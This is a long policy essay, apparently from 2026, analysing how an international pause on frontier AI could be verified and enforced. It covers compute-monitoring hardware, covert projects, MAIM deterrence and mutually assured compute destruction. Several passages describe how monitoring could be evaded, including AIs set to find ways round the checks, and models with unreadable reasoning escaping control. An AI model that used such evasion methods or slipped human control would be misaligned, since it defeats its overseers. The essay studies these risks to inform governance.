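| Power meters and similar sensors, with some of the work run again elsewhere | Whether the declared work is real and accounts for everything the site did | Needs separate computers that inspectors trust, and solutions to several technical problems |

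The sensors would help inspectors account for how a data centre's chips are used. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips has 72 million chip-hours to use in a 30-day month. Its operator would declare how it used them, and inspectors would check samples until they could show that the hours left unexplained were too few to break the rules. The number of hours that could safely go unexplained depends on the rules. If 1% of the hours are unexplained, and each chip again sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, they are enough for 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is over twice MIRI's limit, but less than 0.3% of MacAskill's.

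Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes how inspectors could add a complete verification system to existing data centres. Taps on the cables turn the passing data into hashes, short codes that don't reveal the data but would change if anyone altered it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into a sealed set of computers. These rerun the work and output a short answer to a question both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether an approved model produced the data. Neither country has to trust the other's chips, because each can repeat the critical calculations on its own hardware and compare the results.

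*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire between the data centre and the outside world. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, these would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre. Monitoring the much heavier traffic inside the building would be harder.

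Inspectors could detect a large forbidden training run by checking only a small fraction of computations, because the run would involve so many. If they checked one computation in a million at random, and the run required five million forbidden computations, they would have a 99% chance of catching at least one. They would be much less likely to notice a few forbidden uses of an approved model, such as planning a cyberattack.

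False alarms could be a bigger problem. When a hash doesn't match, the operator may have cheated, but a software bug or a cosmic ray could also be responsible. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. At five million, an error rate of one in a million would produce five false alarms daily. If governments ignored them, a cheat could blame faulty equipment, and if they treated each one as a breach, the agreement would soon collapse. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate each alarm.

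No complete system for detecting secret development was ready in 2026. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they had studied needed years of research, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that its own monitoring technology would take another one to two years. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum version, but the full design in the MIRI draft hasn't reached laboratory testing. One component would regularly wipe a rack's memory to stop its chips from building up the results of secret training. In a first attempt to prove that it had wiped a rack, the engineering firm Amodo Design apparently needed about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A comment under *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the draft's online version, recommends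 starting with checks on how operators use finished models, because checks on training aren't ready.

Even a finished system would solve only part of Coe and Vaynman's problem. It could protect a model's weights well, because a compromised device leaking one kilobit a second would take about 250 years to copy a trillion-parameter model. But the same device could leak a page describing a new training method in less than half a minute. A country would also still have to let people it didn't fully trust into its data centres to guard the devices against tampering, and its rival would know where the buildings were.

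These checks would be even less effective for military AI. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Governments could exempt their armed forces from inspection, but exempt military sites would be an obvious place to hide a covert project. A treaty that covered only commercial data centres would be much easier to verify, but it would give states much less assurance that their rivals weren't developing AI in secret.

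### Informers, interviews and spies

A device in a declared data centre can't monitor chips hidden elsewhere. To find those, governments would depend more on people. Baker and colleagues' verification plan includes whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. All three have precedents and would need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picked loyal staff and punished informers.

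A secret project is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. Suppose each person has an independent 0.2% chance of exposing it in any one year. A project known to 500 people then has a 63% chance of exposure each year, while one known to 100 has an 18% chance. AI that can do research would let a secret project operate with fewer people, so whistleblowers may become less useful just as secret development becomes more dangerous.

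Interviews won't reveal a secret project if the people involved can lie convincingly. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could also use them on dissidents. Intelligence agencies can investigate without a rival's permission, though other countries may have trouble checking the agencies' claims. Such assessments can also be badly wrong, as American claims about Iraqi weapons were before the 2003 invasion.

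Baker and colleagues are hopeful because they would combine these methods with the three types of device. If each of the six had an independent 20% chance of discovering a violation within a year, the chance that at least one would do so is 74%. For the three methods that rely on people, it is only 49%. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, since a government that controls its territory could obstruct several of them at once.

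### Plan A's missing 1.5%

Plan A assumes that some chips will stay hidden. Its team estimates that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The team is 80% confident in this range if the United States enforces the deal competently, according to a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*. Scott Alexander's figure of 98.5% of chips located is therefore close to the pessimistic end of that range. The median estimate is that China could hide the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, before accounting for the chance of discovery. The team says it remains very uncertain and that its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

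OpenAI used only slightly more compute than that at the end of 2025, so a covert project of this size could probably train models similar to the best of that time. The team still expects such a project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the team thinks progress depends heavily on compute, and the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029, when the scenario's deal begins.

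Better methods weaken this argument because they reduce the compute a project needs. The table shows how many years methods would have to improve before the hidden chips could do what all the world's chips could do on the day of the deal. It assumes the covert project learns every new method but gets no new chips.

| Compute needed for the same result | 1.5% of chips hidden | 0.1% of chips hidden |
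|---|---|---|
| Falls by a factor of 1.5 each year | 10.4 years | 17.0 years |
| Falls by a factor of 2 each year | 6.1 years | 10.0 years |
| Falls by a factor of 3 each year | 3.8 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls by a factor of 10 each year | 1.8 years | 3.0 years |

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that recent progress has been a factor of three per year. At that rate, a project with 1.5% of the chips would make up for its disadvantage in less than four years. For that to take a decade, progress would have to slow to a factor of about 1.5 per year, which is why so much of Plan A depends on discouraging new methods.

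This calculation may overstate the danger of a covert project under Plan A. Matching what the world could do in 2029 wouldn't by itself give the project a decisive advantage, because the legal developers would still be improving their AI with far more chips. The same project would be more dangerous during a complete halt like MIRI's, because everyone else would have stopped improving their AI.

A small project might also be unable to use many of the new methods. One participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* claimed that about 90% of progress in methods depends on a lot of compute. If only a tenth of the yearly improvement (measured on a logarithmic scale) helped the covert project, its yearly gain would shrink from a factor of three to 1.12, and catching up would take 38 years. If half of it helped, catching up would take 7.6 years. The participant gave no evidence for the 90%, and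 the safety of Plan A depends heavily on whether that figure is roughly right.

Better methods could eventually make ordinary computers dangerous too. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread across many locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise secretly. But if the compute needed kept falling by a factor of three each year, about 0.1% of those devices could train the same model after four years.

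Governments could respond by restricting the chip supply rather than new methods. A supporter wrote in the *AI 2040* discussion that this might by itself provide 15 to 30 years of extra time in many scenarios. It would be easier to enforce, since counting chips is easier than stopping people from having ideas. Researchers would also have less compute for experiments, so they would probably find new methods more slowly. But a covert project could still learn the methods they did find, and its share of the world's compute would stop shrinking, which is why Plan A does the opposite.

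Plan A's team estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project like this would build AI that surpasses top human experts before 2040 and remain undetected. It thinks the deal is much more likely to fail openly, with a roughly 50% chance that it collapses or seriously weakens by then.

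## How a breach would be punished, and what happens if an agreement collapses

Inspectors who find a covert project can only report it. The risk of being caught deters cheating only if other governments have the time and means to stop the project before it succeeds, and seem likely to do so.

In Gan's example of a pause, deterrence depends heavily on whether the other country would respond to a breach. If it would always respond, inspections with a 32% chance of finding a breach in time are enough to deter cheating. If it would respond only half the time, inspections would need a 64% chance. If it would respond less than 32% of the time, even perfect inspections wouldn't deter cheating.

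### Restarting development and cutting off chips

The simplest response to a breach is to resume developing AI, which a government can do without attacking anyone or asking its allies for help. But the country that cheated keeps its head start, and the threat of resuming development deters only governments that prefer a pause to a race. It does little to deter a government that expects to win.

Sanctions and chip embargoes work more slowly, because a country that can't buy new chips still has its old ones. If everyone else's compute doubled every six months, the cheat's compute would fall by a factor of four relative to theirs in a year. That would be a serious penalty in a long contest but would hardly affect a breakout that took three months. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, so it has less left to threaten. Embargoes are also hard to maintain when they cost companies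 money. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips.

Milder penalties are better suited to smaller disputes. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo suggests that the United States might respond to a training method like China's in Plan A's scenario with tariffs, extra export controls or even exclusion from the next Olympics. Such threats are believable because they are easy to carry out, but a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant would probably ignore them.

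### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government that can't wait for sanctions might sabotage the project. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of deterrence based on this threat.

Suppose the United States starts to automate AI research and seems about to leave China far behind. The Americans may be able to use the superintelligence they build to dominate China, or they may lose control of it and put everyone in danger. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that China and Russia might fear that a rival's superintelligence would bring down their governments or assassinate their leaders. China would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before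 it succeeded. It could begin with covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and bomb the data centres if the cyberattacks failed. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project, so neither country would gain by trying to pull far ahead.

States can deter each other by threatening sabotage without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they propose that governments say in advance how they would respond to particular actions, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. A state that could see that a rival's project was harmless would have less reason to attack it.

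Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that researchers at MIRI and two think tanks, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, have raised several objections. One is that a rival may not be able to tell how close a project is to superintelligence, because data centres look much the same from outside, whatever they are training. The rival might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

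Another objection is that nobody has defined what would justify an attack. A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI could improve in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. An attack could also escalate, especially if it killed people. Sabotage usually only delays a project. The owner can restore a model from a copy and repair the data centre, so the attacker may have to strike again a few months later, against better defences.

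Defenders of MAIM reply that it describes the world as it already is, and that countries can build cooperation and verification on top of it. The first reply is weak, because states may be able to sabotage each other and still not be deterred. The second is better, because rivals that could inspect each other's data centres would be less likely to misjudge a project and could agree on what would count as a breach.

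*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post defending the MAIM paper's approach, acknowledges that a superintelligence would probably have to undermine nuclear deterrence to give its owner complete power over the world. It calls this "a high bar", though it suggests ways it might happen. But a government that trusted its nuclear weapons to protect it would have less reason to risk war over a rival's data centre, so its threat to attack would be less believable. The post also accepts that deterrence works poorly against terrorists and other non-state groups. To keep chips away from them, it proposes that each country track its own advanced chips. It predicts that powerful countries will support this, just as the United States has an interest in Russia keeping track of its nuclear material.

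### Putting data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A would write a similar threat into the treaty. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes it as a version of MAIM. Each country would deliberately make its new data centres easy for the other to disable, whereas under MAIM a rival has to find its own way to attack.

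Under one method, American and Chinese chips would run only while they kept receiving a code from the other country. Either country could switch off the other's chips by withholding the code. In case someone found a way round this, the United States would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, so that each could seize the other's sites if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips before the other side could take them.

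He thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres in northern Virginia, near Washington. The arrangement would cover only compute built after the deal. Each country would store as much compute as it had when it signed, out of its rival's reach, so that it would still have roughly that amount if the deal collapsed.

A critic whom Mowshowitz quotes can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there, especially if they were put there because Canada would be an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz doesn't think this part of the plan is especially hard if it makes economic sense. Kokotajlo would choose another host if Canada refused. He thinks some countries would want the jobs, the money and a share in the data centres, and that hosting them would give a country with no AI industry influence over how AI develops.

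That influence creates another difficulty, because the hosts could destroy the data centres too. The United States and China would have to agree on who could reach which site. Kokotajlo says disagreement over this could plausibly prevent a deal.

### Why a collapse could be worse than no deal

Plan A needs this threat because the plan restrains new methods but lets compute keep growing. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026), Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with flammable buildings. The restraint might last for years, but if the deal collapsed, every country could start an intelligence explosion with far more chips than it had before.

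Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then more slowly. Davidson estimates that it would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, a hundredfold increase makes it about 25 times faster, and a 10,000-fold increase about 600 times faster.

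Gan makes the more modest assumption that quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of AI research. The table takes an intelligence explosion that would originally have lasted a year and shows how long it would last under each assumption.

| Growth in compute | Ten times the compute, five times the speed | Four times the compute, twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 73 days | 115 days |
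| 100-fold | 15 days | 37 days |
| 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4 days |

A commenter on the online version of Forethought's critique objected that extra compute can't shorten everything, such as the wait for an experiment that takes a week to produce a result. If such waiting made up 5% of the original year, the explosion would still last about 19 days even with 10,000 times as much compute. That makes the 14-hour figure hard to believe, but 19 days is very little time to discover a breach, agree on a response and carry it out. Kokotajlo himself suggests that an explosion that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033.

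Unused methods would also build up, because companies would publish even those that governments then banned. A country that broke the agreement could start using all of them almost at once. As the years passed, more countries and companies would also have enough chips for a fast intelligence explosion. Each might be tempted to start one before somebody else did, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

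The deal could also collapse without anyone cheating. Kokotajlo mentions that a war over Taiwan could end it for reasons that have little to do with AI.

How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 70% with no deal, 10% if the deal holds and 90% if it collapses. The deal is then worthwhile if its chance of collapse is below 75%. Now suppose chip shortages would have prevented an intelligence explosion anyway, so the risk is 10% with no deal, 5% if the deal holds and 50% if it collapses. The deal is then worthwhile only if its chance of collapse is below 11%. Plan A's team puts the chance that the deal collapses or seriously weakens by 2040 at roughly 50%, which would be acceptable in the first case but far too high in the second.

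### Could the rivals act in time?

Davidson has three doubts about mutually assured compute destruction. The first is whether countries would detect a breach quickly enough. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. A cheating country could also keep copying its latest models and methods to another site, so it would still be ahead after losing its data centres.

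Kokotajlo proposes publishing records of what AI research data centres are doing in real time. Rival companies and governments could then raise the alarm immediately, whereas monthly inspections would give a cheat a month to work undetected. This would help against anyone who broke the rules openly or hoped that officials wouldn't understand a technical change, but less against a cheat who falsified the records. Davidson fears that a government could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for ways round the monitoring. He suggests that every country train its AI to refuse such work, but admits that people trying to improve the monitoring would need to look for the same weaknesses.

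Davidson also doubts whether the other country could destroy the data centres quickly. The cheating country might have disabled the chips' off switches, and might fly in troops to defend the buildings. He would therefore ban each country from having military forces anywhere near its own data centres abroad.

Punishing a breach gets harder if a third power catches up. If Europe put half of its data centres within China's reach and half within America's, the United States could no longer disable all of Europe's compute without Chinese help, and couldn't stop China and Europe from breaking the agreement together.

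### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Davidson is most worried that governments would be able to destroy a rival's data centres but would choose not to. The United States refrains from launching a nuclear attack on Russia because it expects Russia to retaliate. Similarly, under Plan A, a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. This would discourage governments from punishing a breach, but Plan A needs them to be willing to do so.

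If the United States started a forbidden intelligence explosion, China could either destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. The loss of its data centres would be certain and immediate, while the danger from the American AI might still be disputed. Destroying the American data centres wouldn't help China win the race either, because the United States could have saved its new models and methods beforehand.

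The damage from carrying out the threat would also grow over time. If chip factories survived, the cheating state could soon replace its chips, and if its robots survived, they could soon build new factories. Plan A would therefore ensure that the rival could destroy factories and robots too. By the late 2030s, carrying out the threat could mean destroying most of the physical economy in both countries.

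Suppose a catastrophe would do a country 100 units of harm, and destroying the data centres in 2031 would do it 20. The country should destroy them only if that would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points. If the harm from destroying them rose to 60 by 2038, the threshold would rise to 60 points. The government would then need to be much more frightened of a catastrophe before it acted, and would have less time to decide.

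Kokotajlo replied to this criticism in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in late July. He agrees that the costs would be huge, but thinks this is useful because it would stop countries from destroying each other's compute over a tariff. He expects a government to destroy another's compute only when it fears something worse, such as that country using superintelligence to conquer it. He also concedes that governments might back down. A new American president might believe that companies had found a safe way to build superintelligence, and other countries might be too unsure of the danger to wreck their economies over it. Even then, he argues, the world would have had several extra years to study the problem.

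Those years would be valuable if they produced enough safety research. But his reply depends on governments' fear roughly matching the real danger, and he says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. His reply also does little to answer someone who thinks there would have been no intelligence explosion without Plan A's extra chips.

Davidson suggests a possible fix, which is to let highly reliable AI bomb the data centres when it detects a breach, without human approval. That would make the threat much more believable, but it would also make false alarms far more dangerous. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the system would have about a 10% chance of wrecking both economies by mistake within a decade. Governments would also be giving AI control of weapons, even though the agreement is meant to protect people from AI that governments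 can't control.

### Limit the chips or the methods?

Davidson leans towards avoiding most of this by limiting hardware instead. Governments would ban new AI chips and the factories that make them, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If the agreement collapsed, countries could start building chips again, but that would take a long time, and they would have no huge stock of unused compute ready for an intelligence explosion.

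The AI Futures Project prefers the opposite, partly because more chips would let countries use AI more widely and grow richer during the pause. Kokotajlo also suspects that larger versions of familiar models are only slightly more dangerous than existing ones, whereas new methods could break the techniques that keep AI under control. For example, a new method might produce a model that reasons in a form people can't read.

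Safer methods may also be less efficient. If a safe model needed ten times as much compute as a dangerous one, developers could make up the difference in about 17 months if compute grew fivefold a year. With no new chips, they would have to accept a tenfold reduction in what they could do. Davidson calls the safety benefits of extra compute "a big deal", but thinks developers will eventually have to learn to control models with unreadable reasoning anyway.

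New methods are also harder to keep from covert projects. Davidson would favour methods that work only at very large scale, or that run badly on chips other than those in legal data centres. Nobody knows how well either would work. A reader of Forethought's newsletter added that progress in methods is less predictable, because one discovery might let AI learn from far less data.

Another commenter on Forethought's critique supports limiting chips for a different reason. He doubts that current language models are close to causing an intelligence explosion, because they can learn difficult new skills only through slow retraining. But profits from these models pay for a growing stock of chips that anyone who found a better method could use. If he is right, limiting chips now would make a later discovery less dangerous, but restricting methods already in use would do little good.

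Both sides claim their approach would be easier to reverse. Kokotajlo points out that governments can destroy chips but can't make people forget a method. Davidson replies that governments could start by limiting hardware and build more chips later if that proved safer, whereas removing chips the economy depended on would be extremely hard. Kokotajlo is right about what is physically possible, but his argument works only if governments would really destroy the chips, which is what Davidson doubts most.

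Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree less than this suggests. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and Kokotajlo says he would be "very happy" with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in methods. Limiting chips first seems the better choice unless governments can show, before the stock of chips grows much larger, that they could detect a breach within days and would be willing to act on it. The main risk of limiting chips first is that a covert project's share of the world's compute would stop shrinking.

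## How political systems shape the choices

A limit on chips or methods works only if each government can make its own companies obey it and can convince the other government that it will keep doing so. There is some evidence for the common assumptions that an autocracy can stop its companies more easily and that a democracy's promises are easier to believe, but neither China nor the United States is typical of its political system.

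### Restraining companies at home

The Chinese government can stop powerful companies quickly. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 the government barred companies from making a profit by teaching school subjects, which wrecked a large industry within months.

Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison with AI, because it also uses specialised chips and a lot of electricity. China banned it in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining fell to zero that July but was back above 20% by September. Some miners had probably just disguised their location for two months. Frontier training would be easier to police, since miners can split their machines between many small sites with little loss. But even a government with these powers couldn't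 get rid of a banned industry that was still profitable.

Local officials might not help either. In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), the political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared Chinese provinces' reported economic growth with their electricity use, which is harder to fake. The two diverged more in years when provincial leaders changed, which suggests that officials exaggerated growth when their careers depended on it. Officials in a province that had paid for a data centre might similarly misreport how its chips were being used.

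China's existing AI rules wouldn't slow development much. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion. They exempt AI that isn't offered to the public in China, so a developer can train a model of any size for its own use. Beijing is also pushing companies to adopt AI faster. A State Council plan from August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027. The government could order every Chinese developer to stop, but it couldn't recall the model weights they have already published, and it would have to reverse its own industrial policy.

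The American government has more power over AI companies than its reputation suggests. The Commerce Department's June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The department needed no new law for this, but export controls govern who may use a technology, so a lasting order to stop training would probably need an act of Congress to survive in court.

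China could impose a pause with fewer legal obstacles than the United States, but the United States would have fewer frontier developers to monitor. Both governments could currently slow their companies much more than either government wants to.

### Whose promise would a rival believe?

Political scientists have studied credibility mainly through threats. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis in which each leader can escalate, back down or fight. A leader who escalates in public and then backs down suffers political damage at home, called an audience cost. The greater the potential damage, the easier the threat is to believe, because a bluffing leader would risk more. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders usually suffer more damage and can therefore show their intentions more clearly.

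Jessica Weeks replied in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many autocrats can lose their jobs too. Audience costs require only a group at home that can punish the leader and dislikes backing down, and whose power foreigners can see. The elite of a ruling party can be such a group. Weeks found that states targeted in military disputes resisted single-party regimes about as often as they resisted democracies. They more often resisted personal dictators, who control the people who might remove them from power.

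China used to fit the single-party type well. Since its legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, it has looked more like personal rule. On Weeks's theory, this shift makes Xi Jinping's commitments harder to rely on, even though he faces less opposition in making them.

Later studies weakened the case that democracies are more credible. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser pointed out that many of the disputes in the usual data involved no real threat by a government. Among actual threats, those made by democracies were no more successful than those made by other states. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, examined past crises and found that leaders usually avoid threats that would commit them, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency.

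A pause is also a promise to hold back, and the public may be happy to see it broken. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), a survey experiment by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, found that Americans punished a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then sent troops, but less than they punished one who made a threat and backed down. In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin found that Americans with firm views on trade hardly cared whether a trade policy broke an international agreement. Voters who think the United States must beat China would probably cheer a president who restarted AI development. Audience costs would help sustain a pause only if the public feared AI more than it feared losing to China.

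Alliances are a better comparison because they are promises to make a sacrifice later. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), found that autocracies, but not democracies, were more likely to break an alliance after a new leader came to power with different supporters. But Gartzke and Gleditsch, in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid in a war. This evidence gives Beijing and Washington little reason to trust or distrust each other because of their types of government.

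An American treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate. That is very hard to get, but a president who got it would show China that the agreement had support in both parties. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it just as easily. China's legislature also ratifies treaties, but its vote reveals little because the Communist Party's leaders control the outcome.

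Changes of leader matter more the longer an agreement has to last. A pause that began in January 2027 and lasted the 18.9 months of Gan's example would end before the next American president took office. Plan A would run from 2029 to about 2040, past inaugurations in 2033 and 2037. Suppose the United States had a 30% chance of withdrawing at each inauguration, and China's leader had a 5% chance of changing his mind each year. The probability of staying in for the whole period would then be 49% for the United States and 57% for China. Because either side could end the agreement, the probability of it lasting would be only 28%. A long pause would therefore need inspections and penalties that worked even after one government had lost interest.

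### Who could hide a project?

A democracy can keep a large weapons project secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, although journalists, courts and opposition parties make this harder. More than 100,000 people worked on the project, and only a handful of congressional leaders knew what the money was for. Harry Truman, as a senator investigating war spending, dropped an inquiry into one of its sites at the secretary of war's request. He learned what the project was only when he became president.

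Soviet spies knew much more about the American bomb project than Truman did. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. For a pause, it matters most whether a rival finds out about secret work, and a free press is only one way it can.

American institutions can be slow to correct abuses. The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists the evidence in 2013, and Congress did not end the programme until 2015. A covert AI project might need only months, so a similar correction could come too late.

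An autocracy can punish informers more harshly and stop newspapers from printing what they learn. In the earlier example, a project known to 500 people had a 63% chance of exposure each year if each person had a 0.2% chance of exposing it. If fear cut each person's chance to 0.05%, the project's chance would fall to 22%. China probably has an advantage in keeping a project secret, though nobody knows how large it is.

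Secrecy can also make a project worse. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) explains how Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi weakened the state institutions they needed to supervise their nuclear programmes, which then performed badly. This is more reassuring about small personal dictatorships than about China, whose institutions are far more capable.

AI companies also don't fit the usual picture of open democracies and closed autocracies. A Chinese company that suddenly stopped publishing its models and methods would attract attention, as the American physicists did, whereas an American company that already kept its best models in-house could start a secret project with little visible change. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies in May 2026 to run their AI on classified networks, where outsiders will find the companies'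 work even harder to see.

### What one project would do to checks on power

Much of the work of a secret AI project run by the president would escape oversight by courts, the legislature and voters. People who want a democracy to lead usually assume that these checks will restrain whoever controls the AI. But courts rarely hear cases about programmes the public doesn't know exist, and American law already lets a president tell only eight members of Congress about the most sensitive covert operations. Voters would know even less, and an AI-enabled coup could succeed before the next election.

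Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much a private company can resist the government. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop contract terms that banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. After the company refused, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to suspend their use of Anthropic's technology. The secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

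Engineers in a secret government project could hardly have argued with the president in public, or kept other customers while doing so. But Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the government of AI. The eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements included OpenAI and Google, and Fudan University cites reports that the NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model. Having several companies gave the public a valuable warning, but competition made it easier for the government to find one that would agree.

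In China, a central project would remove some of the few remaining limits on the leadership, such as its dependence on officials and soldiers. But an autocrat also has reasons to fear a single project, because his own subordinates are usually the greatest danger to him. Coups removed about two thirds of the 303 autocratic leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, according to Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how rulers in the Middle East protected themselves by building parallel armed forces that watched each other. Xi might likewise prefer several AI projects that compete for his favour, all under an authority that could stop any of them.

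A democracy is probably still the safer place for a central project, because it starts with more checks and would likely keep some of them. That advantage could disappear unless cleared members of Congress could inspect the project, judges could rule on what it did, and staff could report abuses without going to prison.

### American policy

Trump opposes any deliberate slowdown in AI development. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the US government broadcaster VOA. He also said that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". An executive order on 2 June had recognised that frontier models could endanger national security, but it relied on voluntary partnerships and did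 not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary too. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI. Auditors might give the public an early warning, but a company could ignore them without breaking the law.

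State laws are binding but modest. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. Neither lets officials refuse a training run, so both leave development to multiple companies. However, they create records and whistleblower protections that a national pause would need.

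Some members of Congress want much more. After Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that people might lose control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. One Democrat's post doesn't change policy, but it shows how much the American position could depend on who wins the next elections. A Chinese official would have to consider that whether Washington refused a pause or offered one.

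### How China sees a pause

Scholars at Fudan University, writing soon after Anthropic called in June for the option of a coordinated pause, were deeply suspicious of the proposal. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, three days before it published the proposal and a week after investors valued the company at $965 billion. The scholars thought Anthropic was advertising its technical lead while telling competitors to slow down. They noted that Amodei hadn't signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and that Anthropic released two new models five days after its own proposal.

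These are reasonable reasons to doubt Anthropic's motives, but a self-interested company can still be right about the danger. The scholars also present the proposal as a call to stop, although in the sentence they quote, Anthropic asks only for the option to stop.

Their practical objections matter more. They argue that companies can train AI secretly in private data centres, that new models would appear faster than diplomats could negotiate, and that thousands of start-ups and open-source developers would be outside any agreement. They are right that no verification system is ready, but frontier training needs so many chips that it is harder to hide than they suggest, and most small developers cannot afford it.

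Supporters of a pause may find Anthropic's work for American intelligence the hardest point to answer. The scholars cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic sent six engineers to help the NSA use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. They add that the company's ban on mass surveillance protects only Americans. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that a pause led by American companies would restrain China while American spies kept the best tools. The scholars say companies can't solve the problem without state enforcement, which leaves room for an agreement between governments. They don't discuss what terms China might accept.

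Some leading Chinese scientists have supported specific limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, joined Western researchers in a statement that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A treaty based on that rule would restrict the automated research that could cause an intelligence explosion, but not most other AI.

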